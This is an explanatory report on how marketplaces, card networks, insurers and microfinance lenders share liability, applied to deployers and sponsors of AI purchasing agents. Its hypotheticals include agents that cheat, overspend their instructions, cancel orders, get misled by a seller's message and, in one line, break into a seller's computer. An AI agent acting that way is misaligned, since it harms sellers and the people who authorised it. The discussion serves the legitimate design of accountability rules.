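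An exposure cap of $40,000 a year would protect the wholesaler from most of these losses, but the wholesaler would reach the cap almost every year. Further violations that year would cost it nothing, so it would have no reason to prevent them.

A cap works better if the marketplace uses it to refuse new vouches instead of forgiving losses. Bindschaedler and colleagues apply this rule to single actions by an agent. The locked bond has to cover everything already at risk plus the most that the new action could cost. A $100,000 bond with $70,000 already at risk could therefore cover a new action that risks up to $30,000. An outside guarantor may post the bond. The rule excludes harms that nobody can bound in advance, such as leaks of private data.

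In a chain, the marketplace would have to count the broker's vouches against the wholesaler's bond as well. The wholesaler would then notice whenever the broker brought in another firm, and could object. However, the bond has to be large enough to cover every agent failing. For the 10 members one step below the wholesaler and the 100 members two steps below, the bond would be $1.2 million, although the wholesaler's expected yearly loss on them is only $6,000. Few sponsors would lock up so much money, so full backing is practical only for short chains with few branches.

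Limiting the number of vouches stops the losses from multiplying. If each member can vouch for two others and α is 0.5, every level costs the wholesaler the same $200 a year, or $1,000 in total for its own agent and the four levels below. But the chain brings in only 30 newcomers instead of 11,110.

The marketplace could instead charge only the two nearest sponsors, the firm and the broker. A broker that vouches for ten firms would then expect to lose $1,000 a year on them, however many more firms those ten bring in. The wholesaler would lose nothing when the firm's agent cheats, but with α at 0.5 it already had too little at stake to check that agent. The remaining problem is that neither the firm nor the broker may be able to pay.

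Expiry dates address a different weakness, which is that sponsors vouch once and then forget. If a vouch lapses after 90 days, the broker has to decide whether to renew it, with three more months of the firm's conduct to go on. This helps little if renewal is automatic. It also doesn't make a distant sponsor care more about any one violation.

A sponsor that suspects trouble may let its vouch expire before anyone complains. It should therefore remain liable for what the agent did while the vouch was in force, and the marketplace should keep the bond until the deadline for complaints has passed. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a system for governing economies of AI agents, similarly bars agents from withdrawing money from a shared stake while the group is still working on a job.

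### How card payments handle the same problem

Card networks have used chains of liability for decades. A small merchant often takes cards through a payment facilitator, a company that signs up many merchants and processes their payments together. The facilitator works with an acquirer, the bank or payment company that connects merchants to a network such as Visa. An issuer provides the buyer's card.

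Suppose a furniture shop sells $100,000 of sofas a month and closes before delivering the last month's orders. The buyers complain to their card issuers, which reclaim the money from the acquirer through chargebacks. The acquirer then claims it from the facilitator, and the facilitator from the shop. If the facilitator has held back 10% of the shop's sales for six months, it has a $60,000 reserve and owes the other $40,000 itself. If it can find only $25,000 of that, the acquirer loses $15,000. Visa's rules make the acquirer responsible for overseeing merchants and facilitators, and for any losses by either. If an acquirer can't settle what it owes, Visa covers the other banks.

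The acquirer could owe the full $100,000 because this rule doesn't shrink anyone's liability by a fixed fraction, but it normally pays nothing because the companies below it pay first. If the marketplace copied this rule and the logistics firm failed to pay one sanction in ten, the broker would lose an average of $4,000 per $40,000 sanction, compared with $20,000 under the shrinking rule. The broker would have less reason to watch the agent and more reason to check that the logistics firm can pay.

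Contracts let each company know what the one below it is doing. According to the consultancy note *Visa Card Brand Rules Update to Payment Facilitation*, Visa now lets some merchants deal only with their facilitator, without also signing with the acquirer. The merchant and facilitator must have worked together for at least two years with the same acquirer. The facilitator has to report the merchant's sales, disputes and fraud, and the acquirer has to keep overseeing the relationship. Visa also sets equity requirements for acquirers, so that they have their own money to lose.

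Paying for bankrupt merchants gives an acquirer little reason to worry about a rich merchant that often cheats. Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program deals with this by fining acquirers according to how many problems their merchants cause. Visa (2025) measures these each month for purchases made without the card present, such as online orders:

(fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions.

Visa classes an acquirer as above standard at a rate of 0.5% and as "excessive" at 0.7%. In most regions, these levels apply only if the acquirer has at least 1,500 cases in the month. In April 2026 Visa lowered the limit for a single merchant from 2.2% to 1.5% in North America, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. The payment company Checkout.com lists the fines in *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*. Since January 2026 an acquirer above the standard has paid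 $4 a case. An acquirer at the excessive level pays $8 for each case at a merchant whose own rate is at least 0.5%.

An acquirer with a million online payments and 6,000 cases in a month has a rate of 0.6% and owes $24,000. With 7,000 cases it could owe $56,000. Because its limit is much lower than a merchant's, it has to act before its merchants reach theirs. If half its payments go to merchants with a rate of 1.4% and half to merchants at 0.1%, its own rate is 0.75%, which is excessive even though no merchant has exceeded the 1.5% merchant limit. SeamlessChex, a payments vendor, reports that many processors now hold merchants to between 1% and 1.2%.

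The marketplace could use the same idea to make distant sponsors attentive. It could fine the wholesaler only if the violation rate across its whole branch exceeded a limit, rather than for every violation. The wholesaler could stay within that limit by supervising the broker's checks, and would owe nothing for the occasional failure that no one could have prevented.

Averages can hide small frauds, though. If a dishonest shop makes 1,000 sales and every buyer disputes the payment, the shop adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the rate of an acquirer with a million payments, and it stays below the 1,500-case minimum for merchants. The acquirer still has a reason to stop the shop, because the acquirer may have to refund the buyers. Visa also leaves out many disputes that merchants settle early, which encourages quick refunds but lets a merchant with many unhappy customers keep a low rate.

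A merchant loses access only as a last resort. Chase's *Visa Dispute & Fraud Monitoring Programs Guide* (2022) describes the steps under rules that Visa has since replaced. A merchant with at least 100 disputes in a month and a dispute rate of 0.9% had four months to improve without a fine. It then paid $50 a dispute, with a $25,000 review fee from the tenth month, and after twelve months it could lose the right to accept Visa cards. When an acquirer drops a merchant, it records the merchant in MATCH, a Mastercard database that other acquirers check before taking on a merchant. The networks don't publish the names, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of these merchants were dishonest and how many were unlucky.

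A sponsor that can exclude others may also do so for reasons unrelated to risk. In March 2026, PYMNTS reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had warned four payment companies against refusing customers because of their political or religious beliefs. A marketplace that lets sponsors cut off the firms below them needs a way for those firms to appeal.

### Who pays when an AI agent buys with a card

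Some buyers in these chains are now AI agents. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were making live purchases from independent European merchants. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, Visa's rules have covered such purchases since April, while Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents. Visa requires identity verification and a token that substitutes for the card number. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* reports that Visa also makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

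| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A fraudster pays through an agent that passed the required checks | The card issuer |
| The agent follows its instructions but buys something useless | The cardholder |
| The merchant doesn't deliver | The merchant, then its facilitator, then the acquirer |
| The agent pays in a digital currency and the seller cheats | The buyer |

The issuer's liability for fraud comes from existing rules on authenticated payments. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* notes that the networks have not yet changed who is liable for purchases by agents.

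The hardest case is when an agent buys something useless. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* gives the example of an agent that books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The merchant has done nothing wrong and the cardholder authorised the agent, so the cardholder probably pays. As with the logistics firm, the party that chose and instructed the agent is responsible for what it did.

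The issuer may also be unable to tell whether the agent obeyed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Trust*, addresses this with a chain of signed records. The shopper signs the limits, the agent signs the final purchase within them, and the merchant and the network each see only the details they need. These records could prove that an agent overspent, but not that it chose poorly in booking a one-hour connection.

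An agent can avoid the whole card chain by paying another way. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a system in which agents pay instantly in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. x402 has no chargebacks, so no facilitator or acquirer has to repay the buyer if the seller cheats. Agents could likewise avoid the marketplace's chain if they were able to find sellers there and trade with them elsewhere.

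Even for card payments, these rules mainly protect buyers from merchants. A chargeback doesn't help a seller who sets goods aside for an agent that then cancels, because no payment has gone wrong. The marketplace would still need its own sanction for such cancellations.

### Chains that end in an insurer

An insurer can take the place of the wholesaler and the bank at the top of the chain. Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose that an insurer post the bond for an agent for a premium. If someone proves a violation, the victim's compensation comes from the insurer's bond, and the insurer may also take a deductible the agent deposited beforehand. The insurer gets access to the agent's private records, which a distant sponsor normally can't see.

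That access can restore the firm's reason to supervise, which full insurance removes. Supervising the purchasing agent cuts the expected sanction, which the insurer now pays, from $2,000 a year to $800. An insurer that can see the supervision can cut the premium by $1,200, so the firm saves as much as it would without insurance. If the insurer can't see it, the premium stays the same and the firm saves nothing.

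Hu and Chen prove that agents will behave honestly in a simple model if victims find it worthwhile to pursue valid claims and two further conditions hold. The insurer's bond must cover the victim's loss, and the agent must have more to lose than it gains by cheating:

deductible + value of future business > gain from cheating.

If cheating earns $30,000 and future business is worth $15,000, a $20,000 deductible is enough to deter it. But the model assumes that cheating is always discovered and that the judge never makes a mistake. If the victim can prove only half of all violations, the deductible must exceed $45,000, which is more than the marketplace's whole sanction.

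Hu and Chen also propose layers of insurers. A specialist in language models would test whether an attacker could mislead the agent, and a financial specialist would check its spending limits. A "Master Insurer" would rely on their certificates and post the final bond. Hu and Chen don't say how the insurers would divide a loss. If the specialists lost nothing when their certificates proved wrong, the Master Insurer would be in the wholesaler's position, paying for an agent that only others had inspected. The specialists should therefore bear part of each loss they were supposed to prevent.

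Hua, Peng and colleagues test a simpler arrangement in a computer simulation. Their Agentic Risk Standard covers jobs in which a user hands over money before seeing the result, such as currency trading. The company providing the agent posts collateral, and an underwriter covers the rest for a premium of

chance of failure × (money at risk − collateral) × (1 + markup).

For a $10,000 job with a 10% chance of failure and $3,000 of collateral, the premium is $700 without a markup and $840 with a 20% markup.

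The simulation ran 5,000 independent jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter judged each risk correctly and added no markup, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. With a 10% markup, it ended with a surplus of $3,419. With the premium doubled, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

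The underwriter did worst when it mistook every risky job for a safe one. Premiums were so low that users bought cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt. Users' losses fell by as much as 91%, but only because the simulation lets an underwriter with no money go on paying claims. Real users would have lost much of that protection when the underwriter went bankrupt. A marketplace therefore has to check an insurer's reserves rather than judge it by its popularity or low prices.

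Demanding collateral also reduced failures by 12% to 23% in the tests that varied the markup. This is weaker evidence that collateral screens out bad agents, because the simulation assumes that companies refuse more often when the underwriter demands more, so some failures disappeared because the jobs never took place.

Insurers are cautious about covering AI. Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, reports that large insurers, including AIG and W.R. Berkley, are moving to exclude AI claims from their ordinary business policies. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers have largely failed to price the risk from agents into their existing policies, and that exclusions are growing. Some specialists are entering the market, such as AIUC, a start-up with a safety standard for agents (Fortune, 2025).

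Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, expects a combination of policies instead of a single product, with separate overall limits for AI claims. Insurers want such limits partly because one flaw could lead to claims on many policies at once. Under an overall limit, a $40,000 policy may pay less than $40,000 if other claims have already used up the insurer's total. Before the marketplace lets an insurer replace the sponsors at the top of a chain, it should ask how much of that total is left and require the logistics firm or the broker to cover any shortfall.

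## Why joint-liability schemes collapse

A sponsor that has posted no bond will pay a sanction only if it would lose more by leaving the marketplace. One violation rarely makes leaving the better choice, but several at once can, and the marketplace then collects nothing from the sponsors that owe it most. Joint-liability lenders have had the same problem, most severely in southern India between 2006 and 2010.

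### How one default becomes two

*Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral* (Besley and Coate, 1995) models what happens when borrowers can refuse to repay. Suppose two neighbours owe a bank $100 each, and losing future credit would cost each of them $150. If each is liable only for her own loan, she repays whenever she has the money, because paying $100 is better than losing $150. If one neighbour's business fails, the bank loses the $100 she owes.

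Under joint liability, the bank cuts off both neighbours unless it receives the full $200. When one has nothing, the other would have to pay $200 to keep credit worth $150. She refuses, so the bank loses $200 instead of the $100 it would have lost on individual loans.

The result depends on how much borrowers value their credit. The table shows what the bank collects when one neighbour can't pay and the other has at least $200.

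| Cost of losing credit | Separate liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0 | $0 |
| $150 | $100 | $0 |
| $250 | $100 | $200 |

Suppose two businesses each have a 90% chance of succeeding, independently of each other. With separate loans, the bank collects an average of $180 from the pair, provided that credit is worth more than $100 to each borrower. With joint liability, it collects an average of $198 if credit is worth $250 to each borrower, but only $162 if it is worth $150.

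Two neighbours who both have the money to repay may still default. Each is willing to pay their own $100 but not the $200 they would owe if the other refused, so both refuse if each expects the other to.

In a larger group, each remaining member's share of the debt rises as others fail to repay. When one of five members fails, the other four owe $125 each, which they will pay to keep credit worth $150. When two fail, the other three owe about $167 each, which is more than the credit is worth, so the whole group defaults.

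Social pressure can reverse this. If a solvent neighbour would give up $60 to avoid being shunned for letting the pair fail, refusing costs her $210 in total, so she pays the $200. If she would give up only $40, refusing costs her $190, so she still refuses. Pressure can also make a partner who has the money pay her own $100, but it can't get money from a partner who has none. *Group Lending under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000) summarises Besley and Coate's argument that group lending can do better than individual lending if the threat of social penalties is credible and large enough.

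Close ties between borrowers don't always create pressure to repay. Ahlin and Townsend's *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending* found that Thai borrowers repaid better where a defaulter was likely to lose access to credit throughout the village, and worse in groups whose members shared more with one another. Friends may be reluctant to punish one another on a bank's behalf.

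### A ban on repayment in Kolar

A religious ruling in the Indian town of Kolar let economists test whether defaults by some members of a lending group cause solvent members to default too. On 28 January 2009, a local Muslim committee banned Muslims from repaying microfinance loans, on the ground that Islam forbids interest. Muslim borrowers stopped paying immediately. The ban didn't apply to Hindus, but those in groups with many Muslims now had more debts to cover.

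*Strategic Default in joint liability groups* (Giné, Krishnaswamy and Ponce, 2011) used records of 54,435 loans from seven lenders. It found that after the ban, each percentage-point increase in the Muslim share of a group raised a Hindu member's chance of default by about half a percentage point.

The study also compared loans that the same woman held in different groups, because Hindus who joined mostly Muslim groups might have been riskier borrowers to begin with. She was more likely to default in the group with more Muslims. This also counts against the idea that the ban had simply made default respectable, since she would then have defaulted in every group. When researchers asked people why they had missed payments, 89% of Hindus and 95% of Muslims said they had the money but chose not to pay.

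The loan records can't fully separate defaults caused by the cost of covering other members from defaults caused by pressure to stop paying with them. A woman may have found it awkward to keep paying at a meeting where most of her neighbours had stopped. In either case, the lenders' rules made matters worse, because loan officers could not reschedule debts and treated willing payers as defaulters along with the rest of the group. Giné and colleagues conclude that more flexible lenders might have avoided some of the defaults.

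### When borrowers doubt the lender

Defaults can spread even if borrowers aren't liable for each other. *Borrower runs* (Bond and Rai, 2009) explains that the promise of future loans gives borrowers a reason to repay, but the promise is worthless if the lender goes bankrupt. Each default leaves the lender with less money and so weakens every other borrower's reason to repay. Borrowers who expect many defaults will therefore default too, much as depositors withdraw their money from a bank when they expect others to withdraw theirs.

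Suppose a borrower owes $100, and future loans are worth x to her if the lender survives. The lender has a 95% chance of surviving if everybody repays and a 20% chance if nobody does, and the chance rises steadily in between. Borrowers who could make a binding agreement would all repay if

0.95 × x > $100,

which means that x must be above about $105.

Borrowers who decide separately have to guess what the others will do. Bond and Rai assume that each has a slightly different impression of how valuable future loans will be. They show that a borrower who is on the verge of defaulting then treats every level of repayment by the others, from none to all, as equally likely. She therefore gives the lender an average survival chance of 57.5%, and repays only if

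0.575 × x > $100,

or x is above about $174. If future loans are worth $150, everybody defaults, although all of them would have been better off if all had repaid.

A lender with more money of its own is less vulnerable. If larger reserves raised its chance of surviving a total default from 20% to 50%, its average chance of survival would be 72.5%. Borrowers would then repay if they valued future loans at more than about $138, so those who value them at $150 would repay. Bond and Rai also suggest that a lender could offer especially generous loans to people who repay when others don't.

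Bond and Rai's evidence from real lenders is anecdotal. Defaults at the microfinance programme Childreach in Ecuador multiplied as word spread that few people were paying and that community leaders were stealing repayments. In Burkina Faso, rumours of unethical behaviour brought down lending in an entire urban district. A former microfinance executive whom they quote thinks a decline in repayment is very hard to reverse once the rate drops below 80%.

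News of defaults may also lead to more defaults when the lender is safe. Some lenders try to shame late payers by notifying their friends and relatives. Li, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Shame shared is shame halved*, used randomness in these notices to measure how one person's default affects another's. Each additional peer who defaulted before a borrower had to decide made her 41% more likely to default. Borrowers who receive these notices about their friends can thus learn that they would not be alone in defaulting.

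### The Andhra Pradesh crisis

Private microfinance lenders grew quickly in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh from the late 1990s. The state had already promoted village savings groups, known as self-help groups, that borrowed from banks. Private lenders could recruit members of these groups instead of organising new borrowers.

The first large default came in the state's Krishna district. On 9 March 2006, the district's chief official closed more than 50 branches of private lenders and told borrowers to stop repaying. He accused the lenders of charging too much, collecting debts unethically and taking customers from state banks and self-help groups. Within two days all borrowers had stopped, putting loans worth about $44 million at risk.

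Breza's *Peer Effects and Loan Repayment* studies Spandana, one of the lenders, which then publicly gave up joint liability and promised new loans to anyone who finished paying, however late. By November 2009 borrowers had repaid about 45% of what they owed when the default began.

The timing of the default made it possible to measure how borrowers influenced one another. Spandana's customers paid in 50 weekly instalments and then qualified for a larger loan. On a $200 loan with no interest, a woman who had paid for 45 weeks needed to pay $20 more to qualify, while one who had paid for five weeks needed to pay $180. Each week a borrower had completed raised her chance of eventually repaying by about one percentage point.

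Women who attended the same weekly meeting could be at different points in their loans. Breza therefore compared borrowers whose peers happened to be near the end of their loans with those whose peers had just started. A borrower was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to repay if everyone else at her meeting did. Peers mostly drew borrowers out of default, and Breza estimates that their influence raised Spandana's revenue by 10%. Spandana had already suspended joint liability, so this is evidence for the influence of meetings and neighbours, not for the effect of making people pay one another's debts.

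Lenders grew even faster after the Krishna default. *Rise and Fall of Microfinance in India* (Mader, 2013) reports that the six lenders that attracted most of the investors' money expanded their lending by 89% a year between March 2006 and March 2010. SKS, the largest, added 4.17 million customers in the last two of those years. *The Andhra Pradesh Crisis* (Wright and Sharma, 2010) reports that when a 2009 audit of one large lender found inadequate records and branches where all the staff had less than a year's experience, the lender asked for a different auditor.

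Many households borrowed from several sources. *Andhra Pradesh MFI Crisis and Its Impact on Clients* (Ghiyazuddin and Gupta, 2012) reports a 2009 survey in which 84% of rural households in the state had at least two loans. In a smaller set of interviews after the crisis, 71% of respondents had borrowed from three or more microfinance lenders. India had no credit bureau that could show these lenders what a customer owed the others.

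In mid-October 2010, after reports that harassed borrowers had killed themselves, the state government issued an emergency ordinance. It required lenders to register, banned door-to-door collection and replaced weekly payments with monthly ones. Local politicians encouraged people not to pay. Repayment fell from 99% just before the ordinance to less than 20% by January 2011. Star MicroFin Society, a small lender, went from collecting everything it was due before the ordinance to collecting nothing in towns and 2% in the countryside.

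FinDev Gateway's *The Andhra Pradesh Crisis* (2011) distinguishes borrowers who wanted to pay but no longer saw a loan officer from those waiting for the government to clarify the rules and those who took the opportunity to default. Only the last group fits Besley and Coate's account of strategic default. Some of those waiting may have doubted that the lenders would survive, as in a borrower run.

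Most lenders then reduced or stopped lending in the state. Borrowers turned to moneylenders, and in a 2011 survey most said it had become harder to pay for health care, education and everyday needs.

### What caused the crisis

The lenders blamed politicians, who they said were protecting the state's own self-help groups from competition. The best evidence for this view comes from Krishna district. Repayment stayed close to 100% in neighbouring districts, and less than 0.01% of Spandana's lending was seriously overdue before the official's announcement. Borrowers in Krishna would probably have kept paying if he had said nothing.

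Mader argues that reckless lending was the deeper cause, and he gives a different account of how the Krishna default began. He says officials closed the branches after a demonstration by borrowers demanding the return of their house deeds turned violent. He also points out that lenders had several years of warnings. One came from the analyst Daniel Rozas, whom Microfinance Focus' *The Andhra Pradesh Crisis* (2010) quotes as saying that lenders couldn't control what might set off a mass default but could control how much debt there was to fuel it.

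Private lenders were only one source of that debt. Among 479 households surveyed in 2009, 9% owed money to a microfinance lender, 55% to a self-help group and 67% to informal sources such as moneylenders. *Andhra Pradesh 2010*, by CGAP, a microfinance centre at the World Bank, therefore blames the growth of both private lending and the government's programme.

Other critics emphasise coercion. *Over-indebtedness, coercion, and default* links lenders' collection methods to the suicides and the political reaction. One report that Ghiyazuddin and Gupta cite attributes more than 77 suicides to pressure from collectors, though debts to other lenders and failed harvests make it hard to establish a single cause. Joint liability contributed to the pressure. In neighbouring Karnataka, lenders typically let nobody leave a weekly meeting until the group had paid in full. Lending theory recommends this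 kind of enforcement by peers, but the borrowers may have had no money to pay.

The explanations are compatible. Officials' actions explain why repayment stopped when it did, while heavy debts and harsh collection help explain why so few borrowers defended their lenders. Wright and Sharma recall that customers in an earlier dispute surrounded a party office to demand that it leave SKS alone, but in 2010 nobody came forward to protest.

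Joint liability was probably not the main cause, but it can make a default spread, as it seems to have done in Kolar. It doesn't always do so. After India's government cancelled most of the country's banknotes overnight in 2016, the default rate among microfinance borrowers rose from 2% to more than 40%, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Leveraging social capital in low-income communities has benefits but also hidden dangers*. In the Covid-19 crisis, however, *Does Social Capital Positively Influence Loan Performance Even During a Crisis?* finds that Indian borrowers with both group and individual loans fell behind less often on the group loans. The outcome may have differed from Kolar's because no local authority had told half the members to stop paying, so peers still pressed one another to pay.

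### The quieter retreat from group liability

Many lenders dropped joint liability without suffering a crisis. Grameen Bank redesigned its loans around 2001 and made borrowers liable only for their own loans. Giné and colleagues cite an account that attributes this change to strategic default by whole groups. BancoSol in Bolivia and ASA in Bangladesh also moved to individual loans.

*Commercialization and the decline of joint liability microcredit* (de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2018) checks whether these famous cases were typical. Among 583 lenders, the share of loans with individual liability rose by about five percentage points between 2008 and 2014. The paper attributes part of the shift to the growth of competition and for-profit lending.

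Competition weakens joint liability because a borrower loses less by defaulting when she can borrow elsewhere. Suppose a borrower's only lender is worth $250 to her. She will pay $200 to cover her own loan and her partner's rather than lose that lender. If a rival would still offer her loans worth $100 to her after a default, losing the first lender costs her only $150. She would then repay her own $100 but not the full $200, so the lender does better to make her liable for her own loan alone.

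For-profit lenders have a further reason to prefer individual loans. In the model, a non-profit lender offers joint liability whenever it can cover its costs, because borrowers benefit from it, while a for-profit lender does so only if joint liability also earns more than individual loans would.

The data support some of this. For-profit lenders did use joint liability less. The model also predicts that competition should make for-profit lenders use it more and non-profit lenders use it less. The prediction for for-profit lenders held up well, but non-profit lenders showed no clear response. The test also relies on general measures of access to finance, because de Quidt and colleagues had no direct measure of competition among microfinance lenders. They also discuss a study by Ahlin and Suandi, which suggests that lenders drop joint liability as they gain experience in judging borrowers.

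Group loans can lose out to individual loans in a competitive market even when group loans have the higher repayment rate and could carry a lower interest rate. Arnold, Reeder and Steger reach this result in *On the Viability of Group Lending when Microfinance Meets the Market*, which puts Besley and Coate's game into such a market. Punishing a defaulter hurts her without repaying the lender, and group lending can cause a lot of this waste. An earlier version, *Microfinance and markets* (2009), adds that social sanctions reduce the resulting market failures but don't remove them.

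Lenders may have retreated from joint liability because they found, as in the Philippine trials, that they could do as well without it. Their retreat therefore doesn't show that joint liability had stopped borrowers from repaying.

### When a shared flaw makes a sponsor leave

A deployer with many agents can face the same choice as a borrower with a failed partner. Suppose the logistics firm now runs 20 agents, has posted no bond, and would lose $150,000 if it left the marketplace. It owes $40,000 for each detected violation. It would pay $120,000 for three violations but would leave rather than pay $160,000 for four.

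If each agent has a 2% chance of a detected violation in a year and the marketplace collects all sanctions at year-end, how often the firm leaves depends on whether its agents fail separately or together. The table compares fully independent failures with a single flaw that makes all 20 agents fail.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of violations a year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
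| Chance of four or more | 0.06% | 2% |
| Average sanctions owed | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Average sanctions paid | About $15,900 | $0 |
| Firm's average loss | About $16,000 | $3,000 |

When the flaw appears, the firm owes $800,000 but gives up access worth $150,000 instead of paying. It would therefore spend at most $3,000 a year to eliminate the flaw, even though the flaw harms sellers as much on average as the independent failures do.

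Even if a shared flaw accounted for only a twentieth of each agent's 2% risk, the chance of four or more violations would be about 0.15%, two and a half times what it would be if the agents failed independently.

The firm also has a reason to keep all its agents on one model. If it moved half of them to a second model with its own 2% chance of a flaw, a flaw in either model would cause ten violations and make the firm leave. The chance of leaving would nearly double, to about 4%, and the firm's average loss would rise from $3,000 to $5,940. Using more models would never save the firm money, because its average loss would keep rising towards the $16,000 it expects to lose when its agents fail independently. The firm would pay the marketplace a sanction only if a flaw hit three or fewer agents, and would otherwise leave.

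In the Thai data, joint-liability groups whose members' incomes rose and fell together repaid better. If a borrower's partner fails only when she does, she never has to choose whether to cover the partner's debt. Correlation is still a problem for a marketplace, which needs somebody to be able to pay when the agents fail.

Agents that run on the same model share causes of failure. The misrouted Claude requests of 2025 and DeepSeek's unannounced model changes each affected many customers at once. Neither case shows how often such causes would lead to violations in a marketplace. Agents on different models may share fewer of them, but a misleading message from one seller could still fool several agents.

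If a flaw hits many firms, sponsors may start a run of their own. Suppose a freight broker owes $80,000 for two violations. It will pay if access is worth $150,000, but access is valuable only while sellers remain. If the broker expects other sponsors to leave and sellers to follow, it may value access at only $70,000 and leave too rather than pay.

A rival marketplace has a similar effect. If the logistics firm could move to one where access is worth $60,000, leaving would cost it only $90,000, and it would walk away after three violations instead of four. Returning under a new company name would weaken the sanction in the same way. Marketplaces could limit both by sharing records of companies that leave without paying and of their owners.

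### What each remedy costs

A bond paid in advance makes leaving less attractive because the firm loses the bond whether it stays or goes. If the firm has posted B, it will stay as long as

number of violations × $40,000 − B ≤ $150,000.

Bonds cost far less when they cover independent failures than when they cover shared flaws. If the agents fail independently, a $40,000 bond covers four violations, and the chance of five or more is only about 0.004%. If tying up money costs the firm 3% a year, this bond costs it $1,200 a year. Covering a flaw shared by all 20 agents would take a $650,000 bond, which would cost the firm $19,500 a year. In less than eight years, that cost would use up the value of the firm's access to the marketplace.

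The marketplace could instead reduce the sanction when many agents fail for the same reason. If it charged the logistics firm for only three of the 20 violations, the firm would pay $120,000 and stay. Its average loss would be $2,400 a year, not much less than the $3,000 it expects to lose by leaving. Unlike an exposure cap, this relief would not apply when a firm's agents failed for unrelated reasons.

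Relief does more harm when the sponsor could have paid. Without relief, a large retailer whose access is worth $1 million would pay the whole $800,000. The same relief cuts its average loss from $16,000 to $2,400, so it has less reason to test a model before using it everywhere. Sponsors will also blame the model for their own mistakes. The marketplace could limit relief to firms that stopped their agents promptly, and only when other deployers' agents on the same model failed in the same way that week.

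Penalizing the developer puts the cost of a flaw in the model on the company that can fix it. If 100 firms each run 20 agents on one model, a flaw with a 2% chance of making them all fail would cost the developer an average of $1.6 million a year. The developer would then have a much stronger reason to look for the flaw than any deployer has.

The developer would presumably raise its prices to cover the risk, which in this example would add $800 a year per agent. It would also have to accept far more liability than OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms normally allow. A single flaw could cost $80 million, which a small developer may not have. If a firm downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may have no contract with the marketplace. And a marketplace where most agents use one model can't credibly threaten to exclude that model.

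| Remedy | What the marketplace collects after the flaw | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 bond | $40,000, and the firm leaves | $1,200 a year for the firm |
| $650,000 bond | $800,000 | $19,500 a year, which may keep the firm out |
| Charge for three violations | $120,000 | Weaker incentives for sponsors that could pay more |
| Sanction on the developer | $800,000 for this firm's agents, if the developer can pay | Higher prices, and some developers refuse to take part |

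The deployer should still pay something when the developer is liable, or it will have no reason to limit what a faulty agent can do. Requiring a small bond from each deployer and a larger one from the developer, with relief for deployers when failures have a proven common cause, would give each party some reason to act. But if the developer's bond runs out, sellers bear the remaining losses.

A marketplace can reduce the danger of a run by keeping a reserve to compensate those sellers, as Bond and Rai's model suggests for lenders. The reserve costs money even in years without a crisis, and sponsors have to know about it before they decide whether to leave. Spandana could afford to offer new loans after the Krishna default partly because ICICI Bank owned many of the loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. Without that backing, borrowers would have found it much harder to believe Spandana's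 promise to reward those who resumed payment.

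## What the law demands of deployers and what vouching adds

A seller who loses money because of an AI agent may also be able to sue, whether or not the marketplace requires vouches or keeps a reserve. Suppose the purchasing agent reserves boxes from 100 sellers and cancels every order, costing each seller $200. The sellers can sue the logistics firm for breach if the reservations were binding contracts, but they need another legal ground if the marketplace's terms let buyers cancel.

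### Five legal rules applied to the purchasing agent

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. Under California's general rule, as summarised in the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a 2025 bill, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If supervision costs the logistics firm $500 a year and cuts the chance of a $20,000 loss from 10% to 4%, it prevents $1,200 of harm on average, so a firm that skips it is negligent by this test. The sellers would still have to show that supervision would have stopped these orders. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as a lost sale.

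Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The rule applies mainly to defective products and dangerous activities. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the landowner had to pay. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports that some lawyers see a parallel between escaping water and an agent that behaves unexpectedly, while others object to classing agents as dangerous. A court is unlikely to see an agent that buys boxes as dangerous in the way a reservoir is.

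An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. It is usually not liable for independent contractors, because it has less control over how they work. It also usually does not pay when an employee abandons the job for private purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. A delivery driver who takes a longer route to buy lunch is still at work, but one who drives to the beach for the afternoon is on a frolic. The purchasing agent's cancelled orders were part of its job, so the logistics firm would pay under this rule. If the agent had broken into a seller's computer to copy a price list, the answer would be less clear. A more basic obstacle to applying this rule is that it makes the employer liable for a wrong the employee committed, and an AI agent is not a legal person who can commit one.

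Under joint and several liability, if the logistics firm and the model's developer are both liable for the $20,000, the sellers can collect all of it from either. If they collect it from the firm and a court then finds the developer 75% at fault, the firm can claim $15,000 from the developer, unless its contract limits the claim to a year's fees.

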